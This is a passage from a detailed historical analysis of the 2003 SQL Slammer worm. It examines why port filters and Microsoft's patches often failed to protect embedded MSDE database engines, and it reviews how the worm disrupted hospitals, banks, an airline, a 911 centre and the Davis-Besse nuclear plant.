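Panko gave no source for this claim. It may come from the advisory in which CERT/CC told administrators that the packets would appear to come from "seemingly random IP addresses". Traffic from tens of thousands of infected machines around the world would look that way to anyone receiving it, even if every address was genuine.

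The worm's packets carried genuine source addresses, so a network administrator could trace them to a particular computer, or at least to its network. This could help owners who did not know they had the engine to find it, even if it was missing from every list of database servers.

### Blocking port 1434

Network operators could stop the worm's packets with a filter, a rule on a router or firewall that discards traffic sent to a particular port. Slammer was unusually easy to filter because all its packets went to UDP port 1434, which few organisations needed to use across the internet. If the worm had attacked the port for web pages, blocking that port would have cut people off from websites and might have done more harm than the worm.

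A filter already in place on 25 January could protect an engine that its owner did not know about. CERT/CC listed blocking port 1434 at the edge of a network as a way to keep out outside attackers. In a comment on Self's message, one reader said that his employer had patched only about half of its few SQL Server machines. The outbreak had not hit them directly, he said, and the company's router blocked incoming UDP traffic on almost all ports. Another reader wrote that Portugal's second-largest internet provider had refused all traffic to that port and spared thousands of companies. Both accounts are unverified, but they describe what such a filter would do.

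This protection was rare. Kristoff (2023), a network operator at DePaul University in Chicago during the outbreak, recalled in *Slammer: 20 years after* that only a few networks had filtered the port beforehand. Many operators thought their job was to deliver packets and that owners should secure their own computers. Windows XP had a basic firewall, but Microsoft did not turn it on by default until 2004.

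A filter at the edge of a network also did not block packets sent between computers inside it, so one infected computer behind the firewall could reach every vulnerable engine on the same network.

Most filters went up after the worm had finished spreading. According to Kristoff, specialists in private security groups identified the traffic almost immediately and recommended blocking the port. But a public appeal to block it that Self quoted is timestamped 07:11 UTC, about an hour and 40 minutes after the outbreak began. Panko noted that the FBI's National Infrastructure Protection Center took 13 hours to issue its first advisory. Weaver and colleagues thought a defence would have had to act within 30 seconds to a minute.

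The late filters still helped, because they removed traffic that was clogging networks. But Moore and colleagues concluded that the filters had not limited the number of infected machines, and that only automatic defences could have worked quickly enough.

One automatic defence was to limit how fast any computer could send packets. *Limiting Self-Propagating Malware Based on Connection Failure Behavior through Hyper-Compact Estimators* (2016) shows that the time a worm needs to spread is inversely proportional to its scanning rate. To extend the model's 2.7 minutes to three hours, networks would have had to limit the average infected machine to about 60 packets a second.

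After the outbreak, Kristoff designed a looser limit for DePaul that let each 100-megabit network connection send at most 10 megabits per second of UDP traffic to outside networks. That still allowed about 3,000 of the worm's packets a second, so it would have done little to slow the worldwide spread. But it protected the university's internet link, which a handful of infected machines had filled in January 2003, and made any computer that hit the limit easy to identify. Like a port filter, the limit didn't require anyone to know which software a computer contained.

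Moore and colleagues worried about a quieter worm. If Slammer had stopped sending packets after ten minutes, investigators would have needed hours or days to identify the attack and might never have found many of the infected machines. The worm could have stayed on more than 75,000 computers for later use, and it would have been especially hard to find in a database engine that nobody had listed.

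Slammer kept sending packets for years. The security company Kaspersky recorded attacks on at least 200,000 computers a day in the months before 9 March 2011, when the number suddenly fell by about 90%. These computers were the worm's targets, so the number still infected may have been far smaller. Kristoff monitored about 300 systems across the internet for several weeks before the worm's twentieth anniversary and saw no Slammer packets, though some networks were still blocking port 1434.

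## Why the patch did not reach the embedded copies

Microsoft's patch for the Resolution Service worked on both SQL Server 2000 and MSDE 2000, and owners could download it six months before the worm appeared. Database administrators could install it themselves, but owners of embedded copies first had to realise that Microsoft's warning applied to them. They then had to update the engine to the right version and find out whether the product built around it would still run, and they might need the product maker's help with both.

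### What the security bulletin told an owner

The title of bulletin MS02-039 mentions SQL Server 2000 but not MSDE. According to the revision history, Microsoft added MSDE 2000 to the bulletin on 25 July 2002, the day after publication, and did not revise it again until 31 January 2003, six days after the outbreak.

The severity table covered only SQL Server 2000. Microsoft rated the fault critical for servers on the internet and on internal networks, but "None" for "client systems", which usually means desktop computers. Microsoft said the ratings reflected how people typically deployed the affected systems.

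MSDE did not fit this division. The owner of an office computer with MSDE would have thought of it as a desktop machine, but it also ran a database server that listened on port 1434. Microsoft may have meant only computers that had the software for connecting to SQL Server but no engine of their own, in which case the rating was correct. But the bulletin did not define the term, so owners could not tell whether it included computers with MSDE.

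Microsoft wrote in the bulletin that MSDE came with several Microsoft products, including Visual Studio and Office Developer Edition, but did not mention that other companies built it into their own products. Someone running another company's backup program could have read the whole bulletin and reasonably concluded that he had nothing to patch.

Microsoft's bulletin recommended that any network without internet-connected SQL Servers block port 1434 at the firewall. This advice applied even to an owner who thought he had no database servers, and it would have helped him, but he had little reason to read that far into a bulletin about SQL Server.

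The later bulletins named MSDE more clearly but made the danger harder to judge. In the severity table for the 2 October patch, MS02-056, Microsoft named MSDE 2000 but rated the risk to client systems "None", even for all the faults from earlier patches combined. The 14 August patch, MS02-043, also protected against Slammer, but Microsoft rated that bulletin only moderate.

The patch of 16 October, MS02-061, took its title from a different fault from the one Slammer used. That fault was in web tasks, a feature that turns query results into web pages, and an attacker had to log in to the database to exploit it, whereas Slammer needed no login. Microsoft kept the title when it re-released the patch after the outbreak, but replaced the severity table with a single critical rating that covered MSDE 2000.

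AusCERT's *ESB-2003.0056* (2003), which the Australian security response centre sent to its members on 27 January, reproduces Microsoft's notice under the same title about web tasks. Below the title, Microsoft strongly encouraged customers who had not installed a recent SQL Server patch to install this one because of Slammer. An owner of an embedded copy had probably never heard of web tasks, a database feature, and would have had to read past the title to find this advice.

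### Installing the patch

An owner who understood the warning still had to install the patch, and before 26 January 2003 this meant copying files by hand. Panko quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who called the SQL Server patches "difficult, time-consuming, and error-prone". Administrators could not uninstall the original October patch, although they could uninstall the version Microsoft released after the outbreak.

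Checking that a patch had been installed also took some care. For the July patch, Microsoft told administrators to check the version number of ssnetlib.dll in the folder of each instance they had patched. In its instructions for the October patch, Microsoft called the file ssnetlog.dll. This was probably a misprint, since both earlier bulletins with such instructions have ssnetlib.dll, but an owner who searched for the wrong name might have thought the patch had failed.

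The patch also worked only on an engine that already had Service Pack 2. Products such as Kaseya's, which came with the original MSDE 2000, needed the service pack first. Microsoft's *Description of Service Pack 2 for SQL Server 2000* (2001) says the MSDE part was intended for developers who built products around the engine. Microsoft advised people who ran such a product to contact their software provider.

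Owners who tried to install Service Pack 2 themselves ran into several technical restrictions. MSDE's own setup program could create up to 16 instances, each from its own numbered package, sqlrun01.msi to sqlrun16.msi. The patch files were very large, so Microsoft included only the first package's patch file in the download. An owner whose engine came from any of the other 15 packages got an error message and needed the CD-ROM. The setup program also generally required the CD or network folder used for the original installation, and the service pack had to be in the same language as the engine.

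Large organisations had a further problem because Microsoft's Systems Management Server, which installed software on many computers at once, could distribute Service Pack 2 for SQL Server but not for MSDE. Panko describes Russ Cooper's corporate network, where half of 4,000 computers were vulnerable. If somebody had needed 15 minutes at each of those 2,000 machines, the work would have taken 500 hours.

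### The fix that could undo the repair

Administrators could also remove the protection by accident. The October patch sometimes interfered with how the database ran, so Microsoft issued a separate fix, numbered 317748, on 30 October 2002. If an administrator installed this fix after the security patch and agreed to overwrite existing files when prompted, the fix could replace the patched files and leave the engine open to attack again.

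Microsoft's *A denial of service security issue about the W32.Slammer worm* describes the problem the fix addressed. When an application repeatedly connected to the engine through shared memory and disconnected, the engine failed to release some of the system resources it had used. Applications on the same computer as the engine could connect this way, so the problem may have been particularly relevant to embedded copies, although Microsoft did not say so.

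The revision histories of MS02-039 and MS02-061 show no pre-outbreak warning about overwriting files. On 26 January, Microsoft revised MS02-061 to cover the new patch, and on 31 January it clarified the installation order in MS02-039. Administrators who relied on the bulletins alone would probably not have known about the danger in time.

According to Microsoft's text, the October patch contained the same repair as the July patch, and only the separate fix could overwrite it. This contradicts Panko, who wrote that the October patch itself could undo the July patch's protection. Berinato describes administrators who had patched their systems and could not understand why the worm still infected them. Overwritten files could explain some of these cases, and unpatched copies of MSDE could explain others.

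### Which copies Microsoft could repair directly

Microsoft offered the July patch for both SQL Server 2000 and MSDE 2000, so MSDE engines with Service Pack 2 could be patched from 24 July 2002. The release date of Service Pack 3 is less clear. Panko dates it to 17 January 2003, and *Microsoft Rolls Out SP3 for SQL Server* (Vaas, 2003) reported that the company announced it on 21 January, four days before the worm.

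But Microsoft's *SQL Server 2000 Service Pack 3 Readme.htm Additions* contains a correction stating that the part for MSDE "was not originally included" with the service pack. Microsoft does not say when it added that part, so MSDE owners may have had less than the eight days that SQL Server owners had before the outbreak. They could still use the older patch if their engine met the patch's conditions.

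How a product maker had installed the engine also affected who could repair it. Owners could check the ProductCode entry in the Windows registry, where the system stores its settings, to see which package had installed each copy. Microsoft published a list of the codes for its own packages. If a copy's code was not on the list, another product's setup program had installed it, and Microsoft's Service Pack 3 files would not work on it.

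| How MSDE 2000 was installed | Did Microsoft's general Service Pack 3 files work? | Where the owner got the service pack |
|---|---|---|
| The product's installer ran MSDE's own setup program | Yes | Microsoft |
| Another company's installer contained the merge modules | No | The product maker |
| A Microsoft product installed it from its own package | It depended on the product | Microsoft's instructions for that product |

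Merge modules caused this restriction by making the engine part of the product's own installation package. Windows then treated the engine as part of that product, so Microsoft's patch files could not recognise it as a valid target for an upgrade.

In the instructions for Service Pack 2, Microsoft had told product makers to apply the service pack to an engine set up like the one in their product, compare the installation before and after, build their own patch from the differences, and send it to their customers. Each company that had used merge modules therefore had to repeat much of the work of preparing the service pack.

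Microsoft stated this restriction for the service packs, and its alert about the worm recommended the October patch for any MSDE 2000 with Service Pack 2, so owners were better off if the maker of their product had kept the engine fairly up to date. BindView told CERT/CC that Microsoft's patches worked with its products and that customers needed no special version. Lightspeed Systems gave the same advice to customers with Service Pack 2, but asked those who had Service Pack 1 or did not know their version to call customer support.

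Even Microsoft's own products needed different repairs. Owners of Application Center 2000 had to install a version of Service Pack 2 made for that product before applying the October patch. Microsoft's *How to Install MSDE 2000 Security Patch MS02-061 or SP3* gives separate instructions for Host Integration Server 2000, which had a vulnerable copy of MSDE on its CD. Microsoft told owners of UDDI Services, a directory program in Windows Server 2003, to copy a file from the Windows CD into the service pack's folder before running setup.

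The software development kit for .NET, Microsoft's programming framework, needed its own version of Service Pack 3. Neowin (2003), a technology news site, reproduced the download notice, dated 28 January 2003, three days after the outbreak. Users of Visual Studio .NET had to install this version as well as the general one. A programmer who had installed only the general service pack could therefore still have had a vulnerable engine on the same computer.

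### Waiting for the product maker

CERT/CC notified Microsoft of the fault on 31 May 2002, nearly eight weeks before the first patch, but did not notify Cisco, the next company on its list by date, until 26 January 2003. These dates cover only CERT/CC's own contacts. Any product maker could have read Microsoft's bulletin in July, as BindView did.

Several smaller companies published their instructions or confirmed them to CERT/CC in March 2003. Small Wonders Software announced on 4 March that it had posted directions for updating MSDE 2000 to Service Pack 3. It said all new downloads of its products included the updated engine. Lightspeed's statement is dated 5 March and Kaseya's 26 March. The companies may have posted the advice on their own websites earlier. Hewlett-Packard had issued a bulletin with patch information for three of its product lines by 20 February.

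An owner who did not want to wait risked breaking the product. Berinato reports that MAS 500, an accounting program from Best Software, would not run with Service Pack 3, and that customers who installed the service pack to protect themselves against Slammer had to reformat their machines and start again. For a company that kept its accounts in MAS 500, this could have been worse than the worm, which did not delete any data.

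Berinato tells this story in a passage about MSDE but does not say whether the affected customers ran MSDE or the full SQL Server. Either way, they could not have judged from Microsoft's documents alone whether the fix was safe. Microsoft itself advised owners to ask the application's provider before upgrading MSDE. Vigilante, for example, could assure its customers that SecureScan NX was fully supported on Service Pack 3 because it controlled both the product and the tests.

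The administrator password could also cause trouble. If an engine's sa account had a blank password, the Service Pack 3 setup program prompted for a strong one before continuing. Microsoft recommended setting a password beforehand, unless the application depended on the blank one. An owner who had just learned that he had a database engine was unlikely to know how his accounting or backup program logged in to it.

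Microsoft's sample commands for the upgrade also turned off the engine's network connections. This was sensible if only programs on the same computer used the database, and Microsoft warned owners not to do it otherwise. To follow that warning, owners again needed to know how the product worked.

The analyst's report *SQL Server Updated Against Slammer* (Directions on Microsoft, April 2003) came out almost three months after the outbreak began. It states that Service Pack 3a fixed technical problems that some customers had with Service Pack 3. Its summary does not mention MAS 500.

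### Microsoft's search and repair tools

On 27 January 2003, two days after the outbreak, Microsoft updated bulletin MS02-061 with a link to its list of products containing MSDE. The list covered only Microsoft's own products, so owners of other companies' programs could not use it to check whether they had the engine. Microsoft also developed three tools that searched for the engine, so owners did not need a complete list of products.

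Vaas (2003), in *Microsoft Hustles to Disinfect SQL Server*, described what each tool did:

- SQL Scan searched one computer, a Windows domain (a group of centrally managed computers) or a range of internet addresses, and reported engines that might be vulnerable.
- SQL Check searched a single computer and stopped and disabled any engine it found.
- SQL Critical Update searched for vulnerable engines and replaced the affected files.

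SQL Scan was the most useful of the three for an organisation that did not know where its engines were, because an administrator could search many computers from one place. SQL Check protected a computer quickly, but if it stopped a product's engine, the product would presumably not work until someone repaired the engine and turned it back on.

SQL Critical Update removed one of the main obstacles to patching, because owners of old engines no longer had to install a service pack before repairing the Resolution Service. In its alert about the worm, Microsoft recommended the security tools for every version of MSDE 2000 up to Service Pack 2, including the original release.

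The early versions of Microsoft's tools did not fully support Windows 98 and Windows Me, which many home users and small businesses still had. SQL Check could find an engine on those systems but not stop it, and SQL Critical Update did not run on them. Microsoft's *Resources for combating the Slammer worm* lists only Windows NT 4.0, Windows 2000 and Windows XP as systems where SQL Scan could identify engines.

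Panko dates the release of the tools to 6 February 2003. Vaas, writing on 17 February, reported that Microsoft had released new versions early that month and was already planning a third. Sheryl Tullis, Microsoft's product manager for SQL Server, told her that the third version would be for small businesses and for people who had MSDE but were not database administrators and did not know how to install patches. Microsoft had, by contrast, addressed the July bulletin to system administrators.

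Microsoft also made a version with step-by-step instructions, the SQL Critical Update Wizard, which it says it developed specifically for home and small-business users (Microsoft, 2024). The wizard ran on Windows 98 and Windows Me and could repair evaluation copies of SQL Server, which Service Pack 3 could not upgrade. Owners could use it to find and repair the engine without understanding databases, but Microsoft released the wizard after the worm had infected nearly every vulnerable machine it could reach.

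### MSDE without merge modules

With Service Pack 3a, Microsoft also told developers that the installers of new products should run MSDE's own setup program instead of using merge modules, which it still supplied for existing products. Owners of the new products could then apply Microsoft's service packs directly.

The next version, MSDE 2000 Release A, had no merge modules. Microsoft offered it free under a new licence, with the fixes for Slammer included. Microsoft's instructions required a product maker who wanted to distribute it to write an installer that ran MSDE's setup program before installing the product.

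Release A was for new installations only, so it did not fix engines already on customers' computers. Microsoft still told owners in the installation notes to check with the application's provider that the application would run on Release A. The change allowed Microsoft to repair future copies, but only the product maker could test whether its product still worked afterwards.

### The dispute over blame

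According to Panko, many analysts blamed the organisations that had failed to patch, and administrators who had patched had little sympathy for them. Microsoft had rated the fault critical, and database servers often held an organisation's most important information. One administrator wrote to the trade magazine *InternetWeek* that his organisation had updated all its servers within 72 hours of the patch's release. Panko concluded that leaving systems unpatched because the work was difficult amounted to "professional malfeasance".

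Other administrators answered that the patches took too much time and might do more harm than the attack they prevented. Don Medal, a network engineer at the University of Minnesota's Crookston campus, told Vaas that his staff had skipped the original patch mainly because installing it was so laborious. Frank Beier, who ran a web design company, complained that something else seemed to go wrong every time he installed a patch.

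Administrators had some reason to be cautious. In December 2002 Microsoft released a Windows NT patch that could crash computers, and it did not withdraw it until February 2003. Berinato argued that companies could not reasonably have installed Service Pack 3 within days, because it combined hundreds of changes and they needed to test it with their other software. This is a good defence for not having installed Service Pack 3, but a weaker one for not having installed the July patch, which administrators had had six months to test.

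Schneier thought the whole approach was flawed. He argued that companies could not keep up with about 20 new patches a week and should also monitor their networks to detect attacks on faults they had not yet repaired. He had a commercial interest in this argument because he ran a company that sold such monitoring. Slammer also spread too fast for people to respond to an alarm. But keeping up with patches was hard enough that the worm infected computers at Microsoft too.

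The case against the administrators is strongest for database servers they knew about. The organisation that patched its servers within 72 hours showed that a competent team could do so despite the awkward installation, but not that the same team could have found and repaired every copy of MSDE on its desktop computers. Even Panko, who judged administrators harshly, called the process for patching MSDE "chaotic" and criticised the lack of programs for finding vulnerable desktop machines.

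The six months between the patch and the worm are weak evidence that owners of the embedded copies were negligent. Microsoft's bulletin did not mention that other companies' products might contain the engine, and readers could take its severity table to exclude desktop computers. If a product maker had used merge modules and an engine older than Service Pack 2, the owner needed that company's help to apply the July patch, however early he had read the bulletin.

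In 2003, Microsoft and its customers mostly argued with each other and paid less attention to the companies that had built MSDE into their own products. These companies knew which products contained MSDE and which version they had shipped. They could test the patch and contact their customers, or at least give them a list of components, as later proposals for software bills of materials called for. BindView warned its customers within about a day of Microsoft's announcement, while Kaseya was still shipping the original version of the engine two months after the worm.

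## What happened at the organisations that were hit

According to news reports, Slammer disrupted banks, an airline, a hospital, newspapers and an emergency call centre, among other organisations. Most reporters described what the public could see, such as cash machines that had stopped working, and knew little about what had happened inside the organisations.

The worm could cause an outage by infecting a database server that the organisation knew about but had not patched, or a copy of MSDE that nobody had looked for. An organisation with no infected computers could also lose service, because traffic from other people's machines filled the networks it used. The popular claim that the victims did not know they ran Microsoft's database engine therefore needs evidence of an infection, the engine involved and what the owner knew.

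### Beth Israel Deaconess and FleetBank

The best evidence for overlooked engines comes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Panko wrote that the hospital patched all its servers in July 2002, but infected desktop computers that ran MSDE still congested its network. A year after the outbreak, IT World Canada (2004) reported chief information officer John Halamka's explanation that infections in the research wing had slowed the entire hospital network and interrupted the systems that doctors and nurses used to track patients.

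Panko also mentions an unnamed Boston medical centre where slowdowns lasted about six hours and staff used paper for patient orders. The centre is almost certainly Beth Israel, because he cites the same news report for both.

A few infected machines could do this much harm. At one company Panko describes, only two machines were infected, but the worm's connections used up all of the firewall's memory.

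Nobody has explained publicly how the worm reached the research wing. The hospital later began decrypting and inspecting traffic from its virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection into an internal network from outside, before letting it through the firewall. The hospital may have concluded that Slammer came in through the VPN, because a firewall cannot recognise a worm inside encrypted data, but IT World Canada does not report that Halamka thought so.

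The hospital's computer staff had evidently overlooked the desktop engines when they patched the servers. The researchers may have known about them, because MSDE came with Visual Studio and a scientist who wrote his own programs could have installed it deliberately.

FleetBank's case is a closer example of an engine embedded in another company's product. According to Eric Hacker, the bank's security information architect, the worm infected machines running products that used MSDE, including antivirus software. These machines took down small parts of the bank's network on 25 January, but customers felt no effect.

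Fleet presumably knew that it had antivirus software, but in IT World Canada's account Hacker did not say whether anyone at the bank had known that the software contained a database engine. Fleet and Beth Israel later automated more of their patching and enforced security rules for every device on their networks, so that desktop computers were managed as strictly as servers.

### First Data and Bank One

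First Data, a Denver company that owned Western Union, was the largest processor of financial transactions. Its spokeswoman, Nancy Etheredge, e-mailed an explanation late on Monday 27 January, according to American Banker's *B of A*, a news article from the week after the outbreak. She wrote that First Data had patched most of its SQL servers, but that no patch had been available for workstations and PCs running MSDE until early on Sunday morning. The company believed that these unpatched copies of MSDE had caused its problems.

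Her account conflicts with Microsoft's dates. The July 2002 patch also worked on MSDE 2000, so six months before the worm, First Data could have protected any engine that had Service Pack 2.

Etheredge also dated the server patch to June 2002, a month before Microsoft released it. She probably got the month wrong. If First Data had installed a patch from June and nothing later, its servers would have been vulnerable too.

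She probably mentioned early Sunday because Microsoft re-released the October patch that day with an installer, so that nobody had to copy files by hand on every workstation.

Microsoft at first left MSDE out of Service Pack 3, though in its statement of 28 January it said it had already delivered the service pack for both SQL Server and MSDE. Etheredge was wrong to say that no patch existed, but she may have meant that First Data had no practical way to repair a large number of PCs before Sunday.

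First Data knew by Monday that it had MSDE, because it complained about the lack of a patch for MSDE. Etheredge did not say whether the company had known before the worm arrived. Like Beth Israel, First Data had concentrated on its servers and left engines on ordinary office machines unpatched. But Etheredge claimed only that most of the servers had the patch, so the others may have contributed to the trouble.

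How the infection affected First Data's business is also unclear, and American Banker does not say how long the effects lasted. One possible effect was at Bank One in Chicago, which had installed Microsoft's patches as they became available. The bank said its systems worked well and that the worm had only kept credit card customers from viewing their accounts online for part of Saturday.

Bank One outsourced its card processing to First Data, so the failure may have begun there, although First Data could not confirm that its clients had any such problem. If it did begin there, patching Bank One's own servers would not have prevented it.

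### Bank of America

Most of Bank of America's 13,000 cash machines stopped working on Saturday. Its online banking and customer call centres also failed, and American Banker reported that the disruption lasted most of the day. The bank's spokeswoman, Lisa Gagnon, said in ATM Marketplace's *BofA ATMs impacted by computer worm* (2003) that many of the machines, if not a majority, were back online by mid-afternoon. She expected the rest to recover late that day.

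*Internet Worm Hits Airline, Banks* (Krebs, 2003) reported the bank's statement that most of its 13,000 machines had failed for part of the day. Some accounts, including one on the weblog CyberWarfare Cyberguerre (2012), wrongly say that all 13,000 failed.

Bank of America knew that it ran SQL Server. Gagnon told American Banker that the bank had received the patch in July and again in October. "We applied it, but it didn't work," she said, and added that "we could have missed some servers in the application."

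Both explanations concern servers that the bank was trying to maintain, and Gagnon did not mention MSDE. Microsoft's separate October fix could have overwritten the patched files, but she did not say whether it had.

Accounts differ on how the worm stopped the cash machines. Fisher (2003), in *New Dangers Exposed in the Wake of Slammer*, reported that it had got into the computers controlling them. *The Washington Post* published another explanation on 28 January, which Leo Bicknell quoted on a mailing list for network operators. An unnamed source told the newspaper that the machines sent encrypted data over the internet, and that transactions stalled when the internet became very slow. In that case, the machines could have stopped working even if none of the bank's servers were infected.

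Since the day of the outbreak, members of the mailing list had argued about why the cash machines failed. Burkholder (2003), in *Banc of America Article*, thought members could conclude only that traffic had not got through between the machines and the processing centre. Alex Rubenstein, who started the discussion, thought unprotected SQL servers were a more likely cause because the machines had stayed down for hours longer than the main internet networks, but he acknowledged that he did not know what had happened. Another participant, who said he knew how cash machine networks were designed, wrote that transaction data was never supposed to travel on shared lines.

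The available evidence suggests that the worm infected machines inside the bank. Gagnon told reporters that customer service staff could not reach customer information either. Slow links to the cash machines would not explain that on their own. She also had little reason to say that the patch had not worked unless the bank had found infected servers.

Internet congestion did not disable cash machines everywhere. The CO-OP Network, which ran 15,000 of them for credit unions, reported no problems, according to CU Times' *SQL Slammer Worm Races Through Internet, Hits Online Banking, ATMs* (2003). Congestion could still have made Bank of America's outage worse, but American Banker's *Post-Worm, Louder Call for United Solution* reports that neither the bank nor First Data would discuss what it had learned from the attack.

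### Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and Hally's company

Microsoft knew about SQL Server, the fault and the patch, but the worm still infected its computers. The Associated Press obtained internal e-mails about unpatched servers, and InformationWeek published the AP report as *Microsoft Was Vulnerable To Worm 2* (2003). Rick Miller, a Microsoft spokesman, acknowledged that administrators "didn't get around to it when they should have."

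The worm infected desktop machines as well as database servers at Microsoft, and the traffic flooded the company's network. Miller would not say how many computers were affected or where they were, but he said the servers from which customers downloaded the patch were not vulnerable. Microsoft had deliberately left some other machines unpatched to recreate particular conditions for testing.

Microsoft maintained that its lapse had not caused major problems. Panko, relying on a news report about leaked e-mails, thought the worm had hit the company hard. It is hard to tell which is right without knowing how many machines were infected or how long the disruption lasted.

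At another company, the worm came in through an internal connection. Hally (2003), in *Back-Door'ed by the Slammer*, describes an infection at his own employer, which he does not name. The company's SQL servers supported an application for its customers and stood behind several layers of routers and firewalls. Staff concluded that these defences were adequate after seeing them block the worm's packets from the internet.

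On Sunday 26 January, the worm infected the servers anyway. Nobody was on site, so Hally's team worked out the route afterwards. They believed the worm had first infected a development server at corporate headquarters, then crossed a private line that staff used for payroll and personnel services. A misconfigured router let it through.

The line carried only 56 kilobits a second, far less than an ordinary office network. It could still pass about 17 of the worm's packets every second, and a single packet was enough to infect a vulnerable machine. Hally attributes the infection partly to insufficient patching. His company knew it had SQL Server but had overlooked a way into its network.

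JPMorgan Chase's infection also seems to have started inside the company. Fisher reported that the worm caused major slowdowns on the bank's internal network and nearly halted e-mail traffic. An anonymous employee said the source was a laptop that someone in a London business group had plugged in.

The employee did not say whether the laptop ran SQL Server 2000 or MSDE 2000. MSDE is more plausible on an office laptop, but a software developer could have installed either. The employee also said that frightened staff had put the SQL Server 2000 patch on machines running SQL Server 7, which did not have the fault, and caused themselves more trouble. The staff knew they had a Microsoft database but apparently did not know that their version was safe.

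### The Davis-Besse nuclear plant

The fullest official account of an infection is about the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio, owned by the utility FirstEnergy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained in its notice of 29 August 2003 how the worm got past a firewall that should have stopped it.

FirstEnergy Nuclear's corporate network was linked to the plant's network. The corporate firewall blocked port 1434, but a T1 line (a dedicated digital connection) joined the corporate network behind the firewall, so data arriving over that line bypassed it. A consultant who supplied application software for one of the company's servers used the line.

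The worm infected a server at the consultant's own company, which allowed UDP traffic. The T1 connection the consultant set up gave the worm a path into FirstEnergy's corporate network, where it infected servers with port 1434 open. It then spread to the plant's operations network, according to *US warns nuke plants of worm threat* (Poulsen, 2003).

Computers at the plant began to slow down on the morning of Saturday 25 January. The worm's traffic overloaded the site network until the computers could no longer communicate with each other. By 4:50 p.m., operators had lost the Safety Parameter Display System, a computerised panel for monitoring critical plant functions. It was unavailable for 4 hours 50 minutes. By 5:13 p.m., they had also lost the plant process computer, which was unavailable for 6 hours 9 minutes.

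The display failed more than 16 hours after the worm began to spread. Many internet providers were blocking the worm by then, but their filters could not stop an infected server inside FirstEnergy from flooding the site network. Staff removed the worm by shutting down the server, which cleared its memory, and kept the server off the network until they had installed Microsoft's patch.

#### The danger to the plant

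The Commission concluded that the event was not significant because the worm had not affected the plant's control and protection functions, although losing the two systems had burdened the operators. An analogue backup for the display kept working. The reactor had also been offline since February 2002, when workers found a 6-by-5-inch hole in its head, and it contained no fuel when the infection occurred.

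Matthew Chiramal of the Commission said in CBS News' *Nuke Plants Get Internet Warning* that operators regularly used the two systems to monitor pressure and temperature during accidents. But the Commission did not formally consider them safety equipment. It required plants to isolate safety systems from other networks, or to connect them only in limited ways that kept disruptions from reaching them.

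Markey (2003), a member of Congress, was not reassured and wrote to the Commission's chairman to ask what the infection would have done to a plant with fuel in its reactor. He also asked whether staff at an operating plant could have shut down the infected server without harming safety or having to stop the reactor first.

His questions show why the outcome is weak evidence of safety. The separation of safety systems and the analogue backup were deliberate protections, but the reactor was empty by coincidence. The infection does not show what would have happened if operators had lost both computer systems during an accident.

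#### What the engineers did not know

The Commission said the two main causes were the T1 connection behind the firewall and the fact that the plant computer engineers did not know about the July 2002 patch. It had already warned nuclear operators, in a February 2002 order, about outside connections that bypassed network protection. FirstEnergy's information technology staff dealt with the order but did not tell the plant computer engineers what they had done.

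According to OODA Loop (2003), which summarised the first news report of the infection, plant personnel had believed the firewall protected the network. So they were wrong about their connections, and they had also missed the patch.

None of this shows that the engineers did not know about the database. The Commission's notice identifies the vulnerable program as SQL Server 2000, never mentions MSDE, and does not report that anyone at the plant was unaware of having SQL Server. Markey also wrote that the engineers had failed to patch the plant's SQL server, which assumes that they were responsible for it.

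FirstEnergy later introduced a process for computer engineers to review and install patches for the systems they supported. This is further evidence that the infected server was probably one of those systems already. The Commission does not say who originally installed the database or which application used it. The database could have come with the consultant's software, but the notice provides no evidence of this.

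FirstEnergy also required staff to document every external connection, installed a firewall between the corporate and plant networks, and began filtering data entering the plant network to the same standard as the corporate firewall. A firewall between the networks could have blocked the worm even if the engineers had known nothing about the database or the patch.

#### How the incident became public

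The security news site SecurityFocus made the infection public in August 2003. Poulsen, who wrote for the site, reported that an industry advisory had circulated privately in March and that a FirstEnergy official had e-mailed the Commission in April. Chiramal nevertheless told CBS News that the Commission had heard about the infection "through the grapevine."

The Commission's notice came just over seven months after the incident, not nearly nine as CBS News reported. The infection, at a nuclear plant, stayed out of the news for most of that time. Other companies may have had infections they never reported, particularly if no customer noticed.

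### Continental Airlines and the 911 centre

Continental Airlines had flight delays and cancellations after the worm overwhelmed its online ticketing systems and check-in kiosks, according to Jeff Awalt, a company spokesman cited by Krebs. Panko adds that the airline had to handle transactions on paper. The ticketing and kiosk systems were working again by mid-afternoon on Saturday, but Continental's website was down for most of Sunday, and callers to the reservations line waited more than 140 minutes.

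Awalt's explanation does not show how the worm disrupted the airline. An infected ticketing server could have stopped working, another infected machine could have congested the airline's network, or traffic could have come from outside. Much of the worm's internet traffic had subsided by Saturday evening, so the long website outage makes a problem in Continental's own systems more likely. But the airline might also have kept the site offline during repairs.

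Neither Krebs nor Panko reports whether Continental ran SQL Server 2000 or MSDE 2000. There is therefore no evidence for either part of the popular claim that the airline had MSDE 2000 and did not know it.

CBS News' *Internet Worm's Potential Is Scary* reports that police and fire dispatchers at the emergency call centre near Seattle worked with paper and pencil for hours. The centre served two suburban police departments and at least 14 fire departments. It is unclear exactly how long the outage lasted, or whether the centre ran either engine.

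The weblog CyberWarfare Cyberguerre places the centre in Bellevue and attributes the failure to the worm's random scans, which disabled data-entry terminals. If so, network traffic was the immediate cause, but it could have come from an infected computer inside the centre as easily as from one outside. The weblog is also weak evidence, because it dates from nine years after the outbreak and gives Bellevue's population as 680,000. That figure is several times too high for the city, though it may be the number of people the centre served.

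### Outages caused by traffic from elsewhere

CUNA Network Services, which hosted websites for credit unions, had installed its updates and patches but still lost service. Doug Benzine, a senior vice president, told CU Times that its SQL databases were undamaged, but that visitors to the credit unions' sites got slow responses or none for about 10 hours. One of the large networks that connected the company to the rest of the internet was congested.

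The timing supports his account. Slammer began to spread at about 12:30 a.m. Eastern Time on 25 January, and CUNA Network Services resumed normal operation at around 10 a.m., when the congested network also recovered. Benzine did not know why some networks had suffered more than others, but he expected the answer to affect his company's choice of supplier.

Patching protected the company's databases but not the route to them. Congestion was severe across the wider internet. Panko cites a measurement in which 20 percent of packets were lost, compared with about 1 percent normally. He also reports that five of the 13 root name servers, which sit at the top of the system that translates internet names into addresses, went out of service. CU Times attributed their problems to the volume of packets, and neither source says that the worm infected them.

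Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told IT World Canada that many companies had misunderstood their dependence on the internet. He said they believed certain systems were separate from it, but those systems used the same routers. When the worm filled those routers with traffic, the systems stopped too.

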